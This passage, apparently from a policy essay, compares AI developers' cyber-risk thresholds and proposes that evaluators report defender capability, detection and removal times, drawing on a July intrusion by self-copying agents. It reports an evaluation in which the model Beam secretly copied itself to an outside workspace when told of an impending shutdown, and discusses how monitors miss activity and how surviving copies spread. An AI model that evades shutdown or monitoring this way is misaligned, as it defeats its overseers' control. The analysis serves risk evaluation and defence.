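| Google | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The harm expected without the model |
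| Meta (one of three) | Find and exploit critical flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them" | Defenders |

Meta's threshold is the closest to the gap argument. A model could become much better at finding flaws without crossing it, provided defenders found and patched those flaws first. OpenAI's threshold mentions defences, but a "hardened" system is a fixed target, like a benchmark task.

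OpenAI's policy is less absolute in practice. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company might change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it had no fixed plan for a model that reached Critical, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI put autonomous replication in a separate group of risks that needed more research before the company could set thresholds.

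After the July intrusion and the Astra results, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It expects AI models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models", so that its safeguards improve as the models do. OpenAI is therefore relying on its own defending models being as capable as the models they defend against.

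Anthropic uses both kinds of comparison. Its earlier policies committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The version in force since July 2026 still sets out what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet those standards if other developers don't. It may justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks, which it calls marginal risk analysis.

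### A rating relative to other open-weight models

Reflection's assessment of Beam comes closest to a relative standard. It rates a model's cyber risk as "Limited" if the model causes no material shift in the offence-defence balance and doesn't materially expand the threats people face, compared with similar open-weight models. A "Critical" rating requires that the model would make a decisive contribution to a severe attack or to a broader weakening of defences, and that attackers couldn't have done the same with an already released open model or a frontier model that lacked robust safeguards.

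Reflection rated Beam as Limited. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy hacking challenges, about half of the medium ones and none of the expert ones, which put it behind the leading Chinese open-weight models. Reflection acknowledges that real attackers face active defenders, which these challenges don't include. So although the rating is about the balance between attack and defence, Reflection measured only attack. Its results support the claim that Beam adds little to what attackers already have, but they don't show how well defenders are coping with those attackers.

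Beam also received a Limited rating for loss of control, despite one worrying result. In one simulated task, Beam learned that its operators would permanently shut it down before it could finish. It typically began copying itself to an outside workspace without telling anyone, even though it usually recognised that this wasn't allowed. Its reasoning suggested that the aim was to finish the task rather than to survive. Reflection considered Beam's overall rate of such behaviour low, and the test didn't show whether Beam could get past real security controls.

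Several other models never tried to copy themselves in this scenario, but only because they didn't notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Their perfect scores may not last, since a more capable model would be more likely to notice.

### Can each release excuse the next?

Critics of relative thresholds fear that developers will use each release to justify the next. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned that "Reality does not grade on a curve." Suppose every new model is rated 50 points above the best one already available, and developers consider that gap too small to matter. After ten releases, models have gained 500 points. If defenders started level with the agents and haven't improved, an agent's chance of success has risen from 50% to 95%, although no single release added more than about seven percentage points.

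Anthropic replies that a developer can't reduce the overall risk much by stopping alone. If careful companies pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the loss of hard commitments, but noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them if its competitors didn't make similar ones.

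In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But on balance, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than maintain promises it won't keep.

Anthropic has added some protection against the excuse. It promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. And if Anthropic is clearly the only company about to develop a model that can automate AI research, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. That last rule would prevent the first excuse in a chain, but it doesn't apply when several companies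 are close together, which is when such a chain is most likely.

A fixed baseline would also help. For one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, Anthropic suggests comparing a new model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Later releases don't change that baseline, so the comparison counts small improvements together instead of missing them.

The objection is weaker against thresholds that compare a model with defenders. In the example above, a 100-point limit on the gap would stop the third release, because the gap would have reached 150 points. Developers could continue only if defenders had also improved. The gap argument therefore doesn't support the excuse that similar models are already available. A new model may add almost nothing to attackers' tools while those tools are already far ahead of most defenders.

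### What to report beside the score

Evaluators could make single-model scores much more informative by reporting four other figures with them: the defenders' model, their access lag, the time they take to detect an agent and the time they take to remove it. Here are those figures for the two companies in the July intrusion, with both times counted from the agents' entry into Hugging Face on 11 July:

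| Figure | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defender model | GLM-5.2 for the investigation | Same models as the agents |
| Access lag | No access to the agents' main model | None |
| Time to detection | Not published | 9 days to link its agents to the attack |
| Time to removal | 58 hours to shut them out of its own systems | 12 days to stop all known jobs, 18 to find another version |

OpenAI had the better model and no access lag, but Hugging Face removed the agents from its own systems before OpenAI knew they were there. Anyone who saw only the first two rows would probably have expected the opposite.

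Evaluators should name the exact defender model, the software around it and the computing power it can use. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and a company that could spare only 2% might get very different results from the same model. Testing a typical defender as well as the best one available would help.

Evaluators should report access lag separately for the developer's own security team, partners with early access and organisations that rely on open-weight models, because an average would hide the defenders most at risk.

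**Time to detection.** Evaluators should measure detection time from the moment the agent first does something it shouldn't. OpenAI counts its 30-minute target for alerts from when its monitoring system flags the activity, which leaves out the time before the flag and any activity the system misses. Evaluators should also report the slowest detections and the share of agents that nobody caught, since the best-hidden copies can rebuild the population.

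For an agent that copies itself, **time to removal** is most informative when readers can compare it with how fast the agent spreads. The number of copies falls only if the average copy survives for less than about 1.44 times the doubling time. Defenders should count a copy as removed only when it has stopped running, because a copy blocked from one network can still attack another.

Evaluators would have to update these figures more often than the agent's own score. GLM-5.2's weights haven't changed since its release, but a rogue agent running on them today would face some defenders with much better models than they had in July and others who haven't changed anything.
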